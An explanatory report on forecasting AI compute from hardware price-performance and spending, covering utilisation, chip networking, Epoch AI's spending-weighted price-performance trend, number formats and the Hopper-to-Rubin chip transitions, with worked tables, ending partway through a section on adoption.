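# Forecasting AI compute from falling hardware costs and rising budgets

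## What a forecast of AI computing has to measure

AI computing, or compute, is the arithmetic that computers perform to create and run AI models. A forecast of AI compute estimates how much compute a company, or the whole industry, will have available in a future year. Analysts use these forecasts to judge what future models will cost to train, how many people can use them and how capable they may become. The estimate depends on how much computing a dollar buys and how much companies spend. Forecasters need to define both quantities carefully because chip makers, cloud providers and AI developers publish similar-sounding figures that measure different things.

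### Operations, peak speed and utilisation

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Neural networks mostly multiply pairs of numbers and add up the products. *Estimation*, the documentation for the research institute Epoch AI's database of AI models, counts each multiply-and-add as two FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that many writers use "FLOPs" for this rate, so a reader has to check whether a figure is a total or a rate.

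An accelerator is a chip designed for this kind of arithmetic. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) account for most of the spending, but Google and Amazon also have their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium. The maker publishes a peak speed for each chip, which is the FLOP/s it would reach if its arithmetic circuits were always busy. Peak speed depends on the number format, since a chip processes numbers with fewer bits faster. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU at 4 petaFLOP/s (4 × 10^15 operations per second) with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit numbers and 35 with 4-bit numbers. It also lists 50 petaFLOP/s for a "sparse" 4-bit mode, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Comparing one chip's sparse 4-bit speed with another's 16-bit speed can therefore give a ratio that is wrong by a factor of about twelve.

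The same problem affects the H100-equivalent, a unit that expresses a mixed fleet as the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a 16-bit peak of 0.989 petaFLOP/s for chips as fast as the H100, which makes one Rubin GPU worth about four H100s. For its price series, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the format. Under that rule, one Rubin GPU is worth nearly nine H100s at its 8-bit speed.

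Real workloads fall short of the peak. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload uses, and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, computes it as the model's observed FLOP/s divided by the combined peak FLOP/s of every chip in the run. Memory is a common cause of the shortfall. A chip has to fetch numbers before it can work on them, and the roofline model, which *FiDO* (2022) applies to language models, caps the speed accordingly:

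actual FLOP/s = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (operations per byte × memory bandwidth)

The Rubin GPU can move 19.2 terabytes a second to and from its memory, so a program must perform about 208 operations on each byte to reach the chip's peak 16-bit speed. A program that performs 20 would run at under a tenth of that speed, even if the chip worked perfectly. Text generation is often slowed this way because the chip must read many stored parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) to do a small amount of arithmetic for each new token (a word or a piece of one).

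Published values for utilisation vary a good deal. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models, and Epoch AI's documentation gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the main phase of training on the H800, an NVIDIA chip with the H100's peak speed but weaker memory and connections. For reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training material, they assume 5–20% in their text and 1–10% in their appendix. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a measured value of 21% on NVIDIA B300 chips when training ran steadily, and 18% once the average included slow restarts. This is only one team's run on one type of chip, but it suggests that 40% is a generous assumption for new hardware. If a forecaster assumes 40% and the true value is 20%, every absolute figure will be double what it should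 be, though the growth rate will still be correct as long as utilisation holds steady.

### From one chip to a data centre

Large models need many accelerators at once. A conventional server holds eight, along with CPUs, memory and network cards. Newer designs extend the tightly connected group to a whole rack, and NVIDIA's current rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs. The very fast links within a group form the scale-up network. Slower, longer links form the scale-out network, which joins the groups into a cluster. Many of these links carry data as light over longer distances. Boyle's *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems* describes a cluster of 14 racks with 1,008 GPUs.

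NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes a second per Rubin GPU for the network inside the rack and 0.45 for the one outside it. Specifications can change before a chip ships, and Boyle's article, which announced the system, gave 3.6 for the inside figure. Google draws the boundary between the two networks elsewhere. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* reports that up to 9,216 of the company's chips connect directly in a single group.

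Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* describes racks grouped into pods, with a network that lets every GPU in a pod reach every other at full speed, and buildings that hold many pods. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a later design that can put hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one network. Electric power usually limits how many GPUs a site can hold. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site has room for 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power for everything else at the site.

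These layers matter to a forecast because chips that share a model must keep exchanging results. Austin and colleagues call a job communication bound when the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic, at which point adding chips no longer brings a proportional gain. SemiAnalysis' *Scale-up vs. scale-out networking* cites a benchmark that ran the same language model on closely related NVIDIA chips in groups of eight and of 72. At one chosen response speed, each GPU in the larger group produced up to 4.4 times as much text as each GPU in the smaller one. A forecast based on peak FLOP/s would have predicted very little of that difference.

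### Three uses of the same hardware

Training sets a model's parameters, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. According to Epoch AI's documentation, an ordinary language model takes about two FLOP per parameter to process one token and about six to learn from it. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference would use the same amount after users had run about 30 trillion tokens through the model.

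A forecast also has to count research experiments, which are easy to overlook. Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scale, generates synthetic training data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI separates these preparatory, or "derisking", runs from the final run in its estimates. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for less than half of research and development compute spending at each of the three companies they examined. A company's total computing is therefore a poor guide to the size of its largest model.

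AI developers don't always own the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud providers, while Google's and Meta's AI laboratories use chips their parent companies own. Adding owners' totals to users' totals therefore counts the same chips twice.

### Four prices that people call the cost of compute

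The purchase price is what a buyer pays for the accelerator alone. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $26,000 in 2025. Price-performance is peak speed divided by purchase price. For the H100, it is about 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic.

Owning a working chip costs considerably more than the chip itself. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that accelerators made up 44% of the hardware and energy costs of the largest training runs, on average. The rest of the server took 29% and the network between servers 17%, which leaves about a tenth for energy. Total cost of ownership adds the building, financing and upkeep, and spreads the purchase over the hardware's life. The paper estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 used up about $40 million in hardware value and energy, but the hardware cost $800 million to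 acquire, and a newcomer would have to raise that larger sum.

A developer without its own chips pays a rental price, usually per GPU-hour. That price has to cover the owner's costs over time, but it also moves with demand, so the rent on an existing chip can rise while new chips offer more speed per dollar. Cottier and colleagues found that training cost estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as estimates based on the owner's costs. They attribute the gap to large developers owning hardware or negotiating private rates, so list prices overstate costs for the companies of most interest.

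Users of a finished model pay a fourth price, per token, which depends on the model's size, how busy the operator keeps its chips and the operator's margin. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its inference computing at $2.7 billion, so customers paid about $1.67 for each dollar of inference computing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which is less closely tied to hardware because it also falls when a smaller model can match a larger one. NVIDIA says that Rubin racks cut the cost per million tokens to a tenth of the previous generation's, but its comparison uses one model and one length of text, and the cost of a FLOP has not fallen tenfold.

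### The compute identity

One equation connects money to computing:

compute obtained = dollars spent × peak performance per dollar × utilisation × running time

Multiplying spending on chips by FLOP/s per dollar gives their peak speed. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation gives their actual speed, and multiplying that by running time in seconds gives the total number of operations. With invented figures, $1 billion of chips at 50 billion FLOP/s per dollar would have a peak speed of 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation over a year of 31.5 million seconds, they would perform about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

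When the number of chips is known, it can stand in for the first two terms. Epoch AI's documentation does this for ImageGPT, an early OpenAI image model whose training took about 2,500 days of work by single V100 chips. At 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Someone who rents uses another version, which Denain and Wu apply in reverse to price training runs:

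compute obtained = dollars spent ÷ price per GPU-hour × 3,600 seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The quantities in the forecast have to be defined consistently. If price-performance refers to the chip alone, the spending figure must also cover only chips. Using a company's total capital expenditure (its spending on long-lived assets, including buildings and power equipment) will give far too high an answer. Idle hours must reduce either utilisation or running time, but not both. A year's purchases account only for new chips, so a forecast of the whole fleet has to add older chips that still run and leave out those that have shipped but do not yet have power.

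Forecasters mostly work with growth. Let g be the factor by which a quantity multiplies in a year, so that g = 1.5 means growth of 50%. Because the identity is a product, the growth factors of its terms multiply and their logarithms add. The time a quantity takes to double, in years, is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln g

Suppose that spending doubles in a year and performance per dollar rises by 50%, while utilisation and running time stay the same. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic.

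| | Yearly factor | Natural logarithm | Share of growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2 | 0.693 | 63% | 12 months |
| Performance per dollar | 1.5 | 0.405 | 37% | 20.5 months |
| Compute | 3 | 1.099 | 100% | 7.6 months |

If one input grows by 100% a year and the other by 50%, compute grows by a factor of 3 (2 × 1.5). Adding the percentages would wrongly give growth of 150%, or a factor of 2.5. Over five years, that error would turn a 243-fold increase into a 98-fold one. If utilisation also fell from 30% to 24% in a year, that year's growth factor would drop from 3 to 2.4. Some sources state growth in orders of magnitude, which are base-10 logarithms, so a factor of 3 is about 0.48 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives yearly factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude for its main hardware trends.

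The shares in the table use logarithms because with subtraction they would depend on which change is counted first. If spending doubles and better chips provide 50% more compute per dollar, one unit of compute becomes three. Counting spending first credits one of the added units to spending and one to chips. Counting chips first credits half a unit to chips and one and a half to spending. With logarithms, spending accounts for 63% of the growth in either order. This percentage doesn't show what caused the growth. If companies raised their budgets because computing got cheaper, part of the 63% should be credited to hardware.

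### The order of the steps

A forecaster first measures how much performance a dollar of chips buys and estimates when the next generation will improve on it. The forecaster then accounts for better links between chips, which can lower a cluster's cost and power use and raise the share of peak speed it reaches. These estimates give the cost of an hour of computing. Next, the forecaster projects budgets, including how they respond to cheaper computing, and estimates how spending will be split between training and inference. Dividing spending by the cost per FLOP gives the projected compute in FLOP. Forecasting capability also requires accounting for better algorithms, usually through effective compute, which multiplies physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year.

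## Measuring how much performance a dollar of chips buys

Forecasters can measure price-performance for a single chip or for everything the industry buys. The figure for a single chip is easy to calculate, but buyers take time to move to a new chip, and some cannot buy the best one. An average over all chips sold works better for forecasting total compute, because the forecaster can multiply it by total spending. Epoch AI published such an average in 2026. It rose by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years.

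### How Epoch AI builds the average

For each of 24 accelerators, Epoch AI needs the number of units sold in a quarter, the chip's speed and its price. Makers rarely publish unit sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it estimates them by splitting NVIDIA's reported revenue from computing hardware between chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and dividing each part by an estimated price. The results can be checked against totals from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who put sales outside China through October 2025 at 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its Blackwell count is about 15% below his.

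For speed, Epoch AI uses the bit-weighted peak described earlier, which it calls Total Processing Performance (TPP). The price is one representative figure per chip, and it covers the accelerator without its server. Only the H100 line has a price that changes over time: $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Epoch AI converts all spending to dollars of late 2025 with the US consumer price index. For each quarter it then calculates

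performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

This weights each chip by its share of the quarter's spending. Amazon's Trainium2, for example, has about 66% of the H100's speed and costs Amazon about $4,000, so its performance per dollar is about 4.3 times that of a $26,000 H100 (0.66 × 26,000 ÷ 4,000). But Trainium2 accounted for only $1.3 billion of the $60 billion spent on chips in the last quarter of 2025, so it had little effect on the average. Most of the spending went to NVIDIA's chips, which carry a higher profit margin.

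Without the adjustment for inflation, the growth rate is 45% a year. A forecaster whose budget is in ordinary dollars should use this rate, because the 49% rate applies only to budgets in constant dollars.

### Recomputing the trend

Epoch AI's published table lists spending and performance per dollar for the main chips, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent $0.76 billion on A100s (the generation before the H100) at 0.63, $1.83 billion on the H100 line at 0.80 and $1.19 billion on other chips at 1.28. The average is

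(0.76 × 0.63 + 1.83 × 0.80 + 1.19 × 1.28) ÷ 3.78 = 0.92

The same calculation for every quarter gives the averages below. The last column is the exponential trend that fits them best.

| Quarter | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Share spent on Blackwell | Average performance per dollar | Fitted trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 2023 Q2 | 7.7 | 0% | 0.87 | 0.79 |
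| 2023 Q3 | 11.9 | 0% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2023 Q4 | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 2024 Q1 | 22.4 | 0% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| 2024 Q3 | 32.4 | 0% | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| 2025 Q1 | 42.0 | 47% | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| 2025 Q3 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 | 1.93 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 | 2.14 |

The average rose by a factor of about 2.5 between the first quarter and the last, 2.75 years later, which is growth of 40% a year. The fitted trend grows faster, at 49% a year, because it also takes into account the ten quarters in between. It rises threefold over the same period, from 0.71 to 2.14. The first quarter's average is 29% above the trend and the last quarter's is only 9% above it, so the trend climbs more steeply than a line joining the two averages.

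The first quarter was high because nearly a third of the money went to the "other" group, which includes several of Google's TPUs. Starting the two-point calculation one quarter later changes the rate by eight points, to 48%, so the rate is not very precise. Epoch AI's own 90% interval runs from 36% to 66%.

Growth was also uneven. Epoch AI estimates that it was 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Each chip's price-performance changed little once it was on sale. NVIDIA's GB200, the first Blackwell product in the table, rose from 1.72 to 1.76 in a year, only because inflation reduced its fixed price in real terms. The H100 line improved by 25% over the whole period through price cuts and inflation. Most of the rise in the average came from buyers switching chips. That switch was largely over by the end of 2025, and the average rose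 by only about 2% in the final quarter.

Export rules also affected the average. The H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, scores only 0.32 and accounted for about a tenth of all spending in the first quarter of 2025. Its sales almost stopped after an export ban that April, which helped raise the average. Between the first and third quarters of 2025, the average rose by 42%; excluding the H20, it would have risen by 30%.

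### The effect of number formats

TPP makes chips comparable when their makers quote speeds in different number formats. The H100's TPP is about the same with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles its speed. But a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic on the same H100 gets twice as many operations per dollar, and Epoch AI's average doesn't reflect this gain.

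The gap widens when a developer changes both the chip and the number format. By Epoch AI's measure, the GB200 offers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Moving from 16-bit arithmetic on H100s to 8-bit arithmetic on GB200s would give a developer about 3.5 times as many operations per dollar, and moving to 4-bit arithmetic on GB200s would give about seven times as many. These gains hold only if the model works as well at lower precision.

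Developers who still train in 16-bit arithmetic can gain less from new chips than TPP suggests. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which is too new for Epoch AI's table, counts as nearly nine H100s at its 8-bit speed but only about four in 16-bit arithmetic. If the newest chips gain most of their speed in the smaller formats, the average will overstate progress for these developers.

How much this matters depends on how quickly developers change formats. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) covers 272 models whose training format the institute could identify. Two 16-bit formats each reached half of new models in about three years and became the default within five. If 8-bit training follows the same pattern, it would become standard around 2028. Training in 4 bits might follow, but it was still hard to keep stable when Epoch AI published the analysis.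 Many developers of leading models don't disclose their format, and new formats tend to appear first in larger models, so the data could understate adoption.

As a rough guide, halving the number of bits over four years would add about 19% a year to the number of operations a dollar buys. Combined with 49% annual growth, that makes 77% a year. A forecaster shouldn't extend the extra growth very far, because only two halvings separate 16 bits from 4.

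### Why earlier estimates were lower

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave Epoch AI's previous estimate for leading data-centre chips. At 30% a year, price-performance doubles every 2.6 years. Epoch AI used launch prices, dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU NVIDIA server by eight and adjusting for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. Each GPU's price therefore included a share of the server and its internal links. Each GPU model counted once, however many units NVIDIA sold. The estimate dates from October 2024, just as the first Blackwell chips appear in the sales data, so it missed the period in which the newer average rose fastest.

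These rates measure speed per dollar and are easily confused with the growth of speed alone. Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit speed of machine-learning chips has risen by 36% a year. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a study by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, which covered only NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and found that their 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, or grew by 62% a year. Neither figure accounts for price. After adjusting for inflation, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, so speed has grown much faster than speed per dollar.

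A 2022 study by Epoch AI covered 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It combined two existing datasets and included many gaming graphics cards. The study found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 33% a year. Growth was faster, at about 40% a year, among the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning. It was slower, at about 26%, among the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month. Epoch AI concluded at the time that a doubling time below two years was implausible.

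Its newer estimate of 1.7 years is below that limit, but the 2022 study fits a trend through chip models by release date, while the 2026 average tracks spending. The earlier study also suggested that part of the faster growth among machine-learning GPUs came from laboratories choosing better GPUs, and that the hardware itself might not have improved faster than usual. The 49% may also partly reflect buyers' choices, so it is a good measure of what they got for their money in those three years but a weaker guide to how fast chip designers can keep improving their products.

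The choice of number format can make an even bigger difference. The 2022 study lists Bergal's 2019 estimates that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years (17% growth a year) for 32-bit arithmetic and every 1.8 years (47% a year) for 16-bit arithmetic in which the chip multiplies and adds in one step. Epoch AI noted that the faster estimate rested on only nine data points, and Epoch AI's own 16-bit trend was about as fast as its 32-bit trend.

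Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* divides each GPU's peak 32-bit speed by its purchase price in 2024 dollars. It draws on Epoch AI's database of more than 180 accelerators and includes only GPUs used to train large models or designed for machine learning. According to its notes, however, AI training usually runs in faster, lower-precision formats.

A forecaster who used the 32-bit series for today's AI chips would miss most of the improvement that AI developers are paying for. Epoch AI lists a 32-bit speed of 67 trillion FLOP/s for the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, and 80 trillion for Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300. That is an improvement of only 19%. The midpoint of Epoch AI's price range for the GB300 is about $43,000, against $26,000 for the H100 line in 2025. On those prices, 32-bit performance per dollar fell by 28% from one generation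 to the next, while TPP per dollar more than doubled.

### How far the result depends on prices

Buyers negotiate chip prices privately, and most recent AI chips have no official list price. When there is a list price, it can differ greatly from what buyers pay. NVIDIA launched its eight-GPU A100 server at a list price of $199,000, or about $25,000 per GPU, but by 2023 a single A100 sold for about $10,000. The list price included the rest of the server, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

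Epoch AI relies on reported transactions, executives' statements and order values, which often conflict. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put the price of an H100 GPU at about $24,000 in May 2023. Analysts' estimates in early 2024 ranged from $25,000 to $40,000, though some may have included the server. NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang said the company sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI estimates nearly $30,000 each based on NVIDIA's revenue.

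The H100's price affects the trend because the chip accounted for most of the spending in the early quarters and almost none at the end. If buyers paid $24,000 throughout, the averages for 2023 rise to around 1, the final average barely changes, and the fitted growth rate drops from 49% to about 40%. Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66% doesn't fully account for this kind of error. Epoch AI calculated the interval by bootstrap resampling, which means refitting the trend to many random samples of the data. This shows how much the fit depends on which quarters are in the sample, but it can't correct a price that is wrong in all of them.

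Leaving out server costs matters less for growth in performance per dollar, because including them would lower the figures for the H100 and Blackwell generations by similar proportions. A complete H100 server costs about 38% more than its GPUs alone, by one estimate, and Epoch AI describes the premium for Blackwell racks as broadly similar.

### Google's and Amazon's chips at cost

The average treats chips that companies design for themselves differently from chips on general sale. An NVIDIA price includes NVIDIA's profit, a gross margin of about 75% across its GPUs. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which handles physical design and arranges manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's margin:

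price to Google = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

The TPU v6e costs an estimated $1,600–1,900 to make. With the seller's margin of around 60%, Google pays about $4,100. Epoch AI estimates $12,000 for the newer v7, while other analysts' figures range from $8,000 to $13,000. The estimates exclude Google's own design costs.

At these low prices, the v6e delivered 5.88 times the performance per dollar of an H100 in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 4.38 times for Trainium2 and 2.33 times for the GB300. The comparison is fair for Google and Amazon, but outside customers couldn't buy the chips at those prices. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives a rental price of $2.70 an hour for the v6e. At that rate, a customer would pay the chip's $4,100 cost in about nine weeks, although the rent also has to cover the server, building and power.

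If Google and Amazon sold these two chips at a 60% gross margin, their prices would be 2.5 times as high. The v6e's score would fall to 2.35 and Trainium2's to 1.75, almost exactly the scores of the GB300 and GB200. The average for the quarter would fall from 2.32 to about 2.16, and a little further if the prices of the older TPUs and the v7 were raised in the same way. Much of these chips' advantage may therefore come from the profit that Epoch AI's prices leave out.

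The effect on the average is modest so far because the two chips made up only 5% of spending in that quarter. If buyers shift towards custom chips such as TPUs, the average will rise even in a year when no chip improves. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to other companies, which should eventually provide a real market price.

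The TPU volumes are uncertain as well. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a revision to its model of TPU volumes that raised estimated computing power by 36% and total cost by less than 3%, mainly because newer chips had entered production faster than previously assumed. The revision therefore raised the estimated performance per dollar of Google's purchases by about a third, though the chips themselves had not changed.

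### Peak speed and useful work

Every series described so far uses peak speed, but utilisation may change from one generation to the next, because a new generation can improve memory and links between chips by more or less than it improves arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an index, introduced by Epoch AI in November 2026, that accounts for arithmetic, memory and links between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. Each modelled request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process.

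By this measure, one GB300 can do eight times the work of an H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index. At the prices given earlier, that is nearly five times as much work per dollar, about double the improvement in Epoch AI's price-performance table. The total capacity of all chips sold shows a similar gap. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit peak capacity grew 2.6-fold.

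The index estimates what the hardware could do and leaves out the quality of the software. When Epoch AI checked it against the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. The eightfold ratio could still be right, because the H200 might fall short by the same proportion. Still, peak speed per dollar probably understates what buyers gained from Blackwell for this type of work. There is less reason to expect so large a difference in training, where arithmetic is more often the limit.

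### A short window

The 12 quarters contain only one complete change of chip generation, from Hopper to Blackwell. Measured growth was about 8% a year up to the third quarter of 2024 and 91% a year from then to the end of 2025. Any rate measured over two or three years therefore depends heavily on when new generations arrive.

A longer comparison gives some support to the higher estimate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, or a little under 50% improvement a year over nine years. But this comparison uses only two chips, both from NVIDIA, and is weak evidence about the next few years. Epoch AI's inference index suggests that Blackwell was an unusually large step. The index gives a gain of about 2.2 times from the GB300 to the Rubin generation, compared with eight times for the previous step.

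For a forecast several years ahead, 40% a year is a more cautious central assumption than 49%. It matches the growth between the first and last quarters and the fitted rate when the H100 is assumed to be cheaper, and it lies within Epoch AI's interval. Rates of 30% and 50% are reasonable low and high cases. Over five years, performance per dollar would rise 3.7-fold at 30%, 5.4-fold at 40% and 7.6-fold at 50%, so the choice of rate alone can change projected compute by a factor of two.

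## Estimating when a new chip generation lowers costs

Performance per dollar may grow by 40% a year on average, but most of the growth comes while buyers are moving to a new generation of chips. To predict when costs will fall, a forecaster has to know when the next generation ships, how quickly buyers adopt it and how much it improves performance per dollar.

### Shipping dates

A chip's announcement date is a poor guide to when it will lower costs. Jensen Huang presented Rubin in January 2026 (Observer, *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips*, 2026), and in June NVIDIA said production was still ramping up. The first production shipments came in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A forecast that assumed lower costs from January would have been at least half a year early.

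The table gives shipping dates and NVIDIA's specifications for a single GPU of each generation.

| GPU | Shipping from | Transistors (billion) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Smallest floating-point format | GPUs in scale-up group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 54 | 1.6 | 16-bit | 8 |
| H100 | October 2022 | 80 | 3.35 | 8-bit | 8 |
| GB200 | Late 2024 | 208 | 8 | 4-bit | 72 |
| GB300 | September 2025 | 208 | 8 | 4-bit | 72 |
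| Vera Rubin | August–October 2026 | 336 | 19.2 | 4-bit | 72 |

The GB300 date comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia claims software and hardware upgrades allow Blackwell Ultra GB300 to dominate*, which reported that shipments were due to start that month. More than two years passed between the A100 and the H100, and again between the H100 and the GB200. The GB300 and Rubin each followed its predecessor within about a year.

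Google and Amazon have released new chips at a similar pace. Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 became available to cloud customers in December 2024. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) dates the release of Google's next TPU, Ironwood, to November 2025 and the first Trainium3 shipments to December 2025. Both companies can use their chips before renting them out, so their own costs may fall before the cloud release date.

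NVIDIA's roadmap puts Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman, an entirely new design, in 2028. In November 2026, interim chief executive Colette Kress said in NVIDIA's results that the roadmap was on track. These are still planned dates, so a cautious forecaster would add a few months to each.

### What improved at each step

The H100 had about 50% more transistors than the A100 and twice the memory bandwidth, and it added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. The GB200 joined two large pieces of silicon in one package, which more than doubled the transistor count, and extended the scale-up group from one server to a rack.

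Grouping 72 GPUs instead of eight helps at some response speeds and not at others. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) tested Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72 and in servers of eight. When each user received 60 tokens a second, a GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in the server. At 130 tokens a second, the rack lost nearly all of that advantage and cost more per token. At that speed the system handles fewer requests at once, so the work fits within eight GPUs.

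The GB300 was a smaller step. It has the same number of transistors, memory bandwidth, and 8-bit and 16-bit speeds as the GB200. NVIDIA lists 1.5 times the 4-bit speed and up to 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 186 in the GB200 systems NVIDIA tested.

Rubin brought a larger increase in memory bandwidth, to 2.4 times the GB300's on NVIDIA's current figures. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gave 2.8 times in July, before the chip shipped. Bandwidth typically rises two- to threefold with each generation, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, but memory latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, hasn't improved.

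Rubin can also store each of a model's parameters as a 3-bit code. Each code refers to one of eight values in a table that 512 parameters share, and the chip then multiplies in 8-bit arithmetic. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1,094 gigabytes in this form, compared with 1,488 in a common 4-bit format. A GPU that reads fewer bytes can generate text faster, but its peak FLOP/s stays the same, so a price-performance series would not show the gain. Accuracy with 3-bit codes will depend on how well developers choose the values in the tables.

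### The Vera Rubin ramp

Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That was about 19% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, close to the 20% that Kress had predicted in August, according to Exame's *Nvidia mais que dobra receita de data centers* (2026).

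NVIDIA calls Rubin's ramp the fastest of any product in its history. Rubin started well ahead of Blackwell in dollars, but at about the same share of the market. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that buyers spent about $7.7 billion on Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2024 and nearly $20 billion in the next quarter. Blackwell took 20% of spending in its first quarter. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI counts only chips and includes those from other companies, while NVIDIA's figure for the Rubin platform probably includes other parts of the rack.

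NVIDIA also told investors that large cloud companies put Rubin systems into production in about one month, half the time Grace Blackwell systems took. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but Ibarra and colleagues give reasons to expect it. The trays that hold Rubin's chips have no internal cables, and NVIDIA had already fixed many problems with the copper connections inside the rack. Programmers also had less to rewrite, because Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels (the small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on a GPU), whereas Blackwell could not run Hopper's.

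Feynman will require many new kernels, so its early adoption may look more like Blackwell's than Rubin's.

### How adoption changes the average

Suppose that a new generation offers twice the performance per dollar of the old one. If s is its share of spending, the average performance per dollar of new purchases is

average = (1 − s) × 1 + s × 2 = 1 + s

As the share goes from 0 to 20, 50 and 80%, the average rises from 1.0 to 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, even though neither chip improves.

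The calculation requires each chip's share of spending rather than its share of units. If the new chip costs twice as much as the old one and buyers purchase equal numbers of each, two-thirds of the money goes to the new chip. The average is then 1.67, instead of the 1.5 that unit shares would give.

New purchases make up only part of the computing a company runs. Suppose it already owns old chips that cost $300 million, spends another $100 million each period and retires nothing.

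| Period | New generation's share of spending | Average for new purchases | Average for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.8 | 1.21 |

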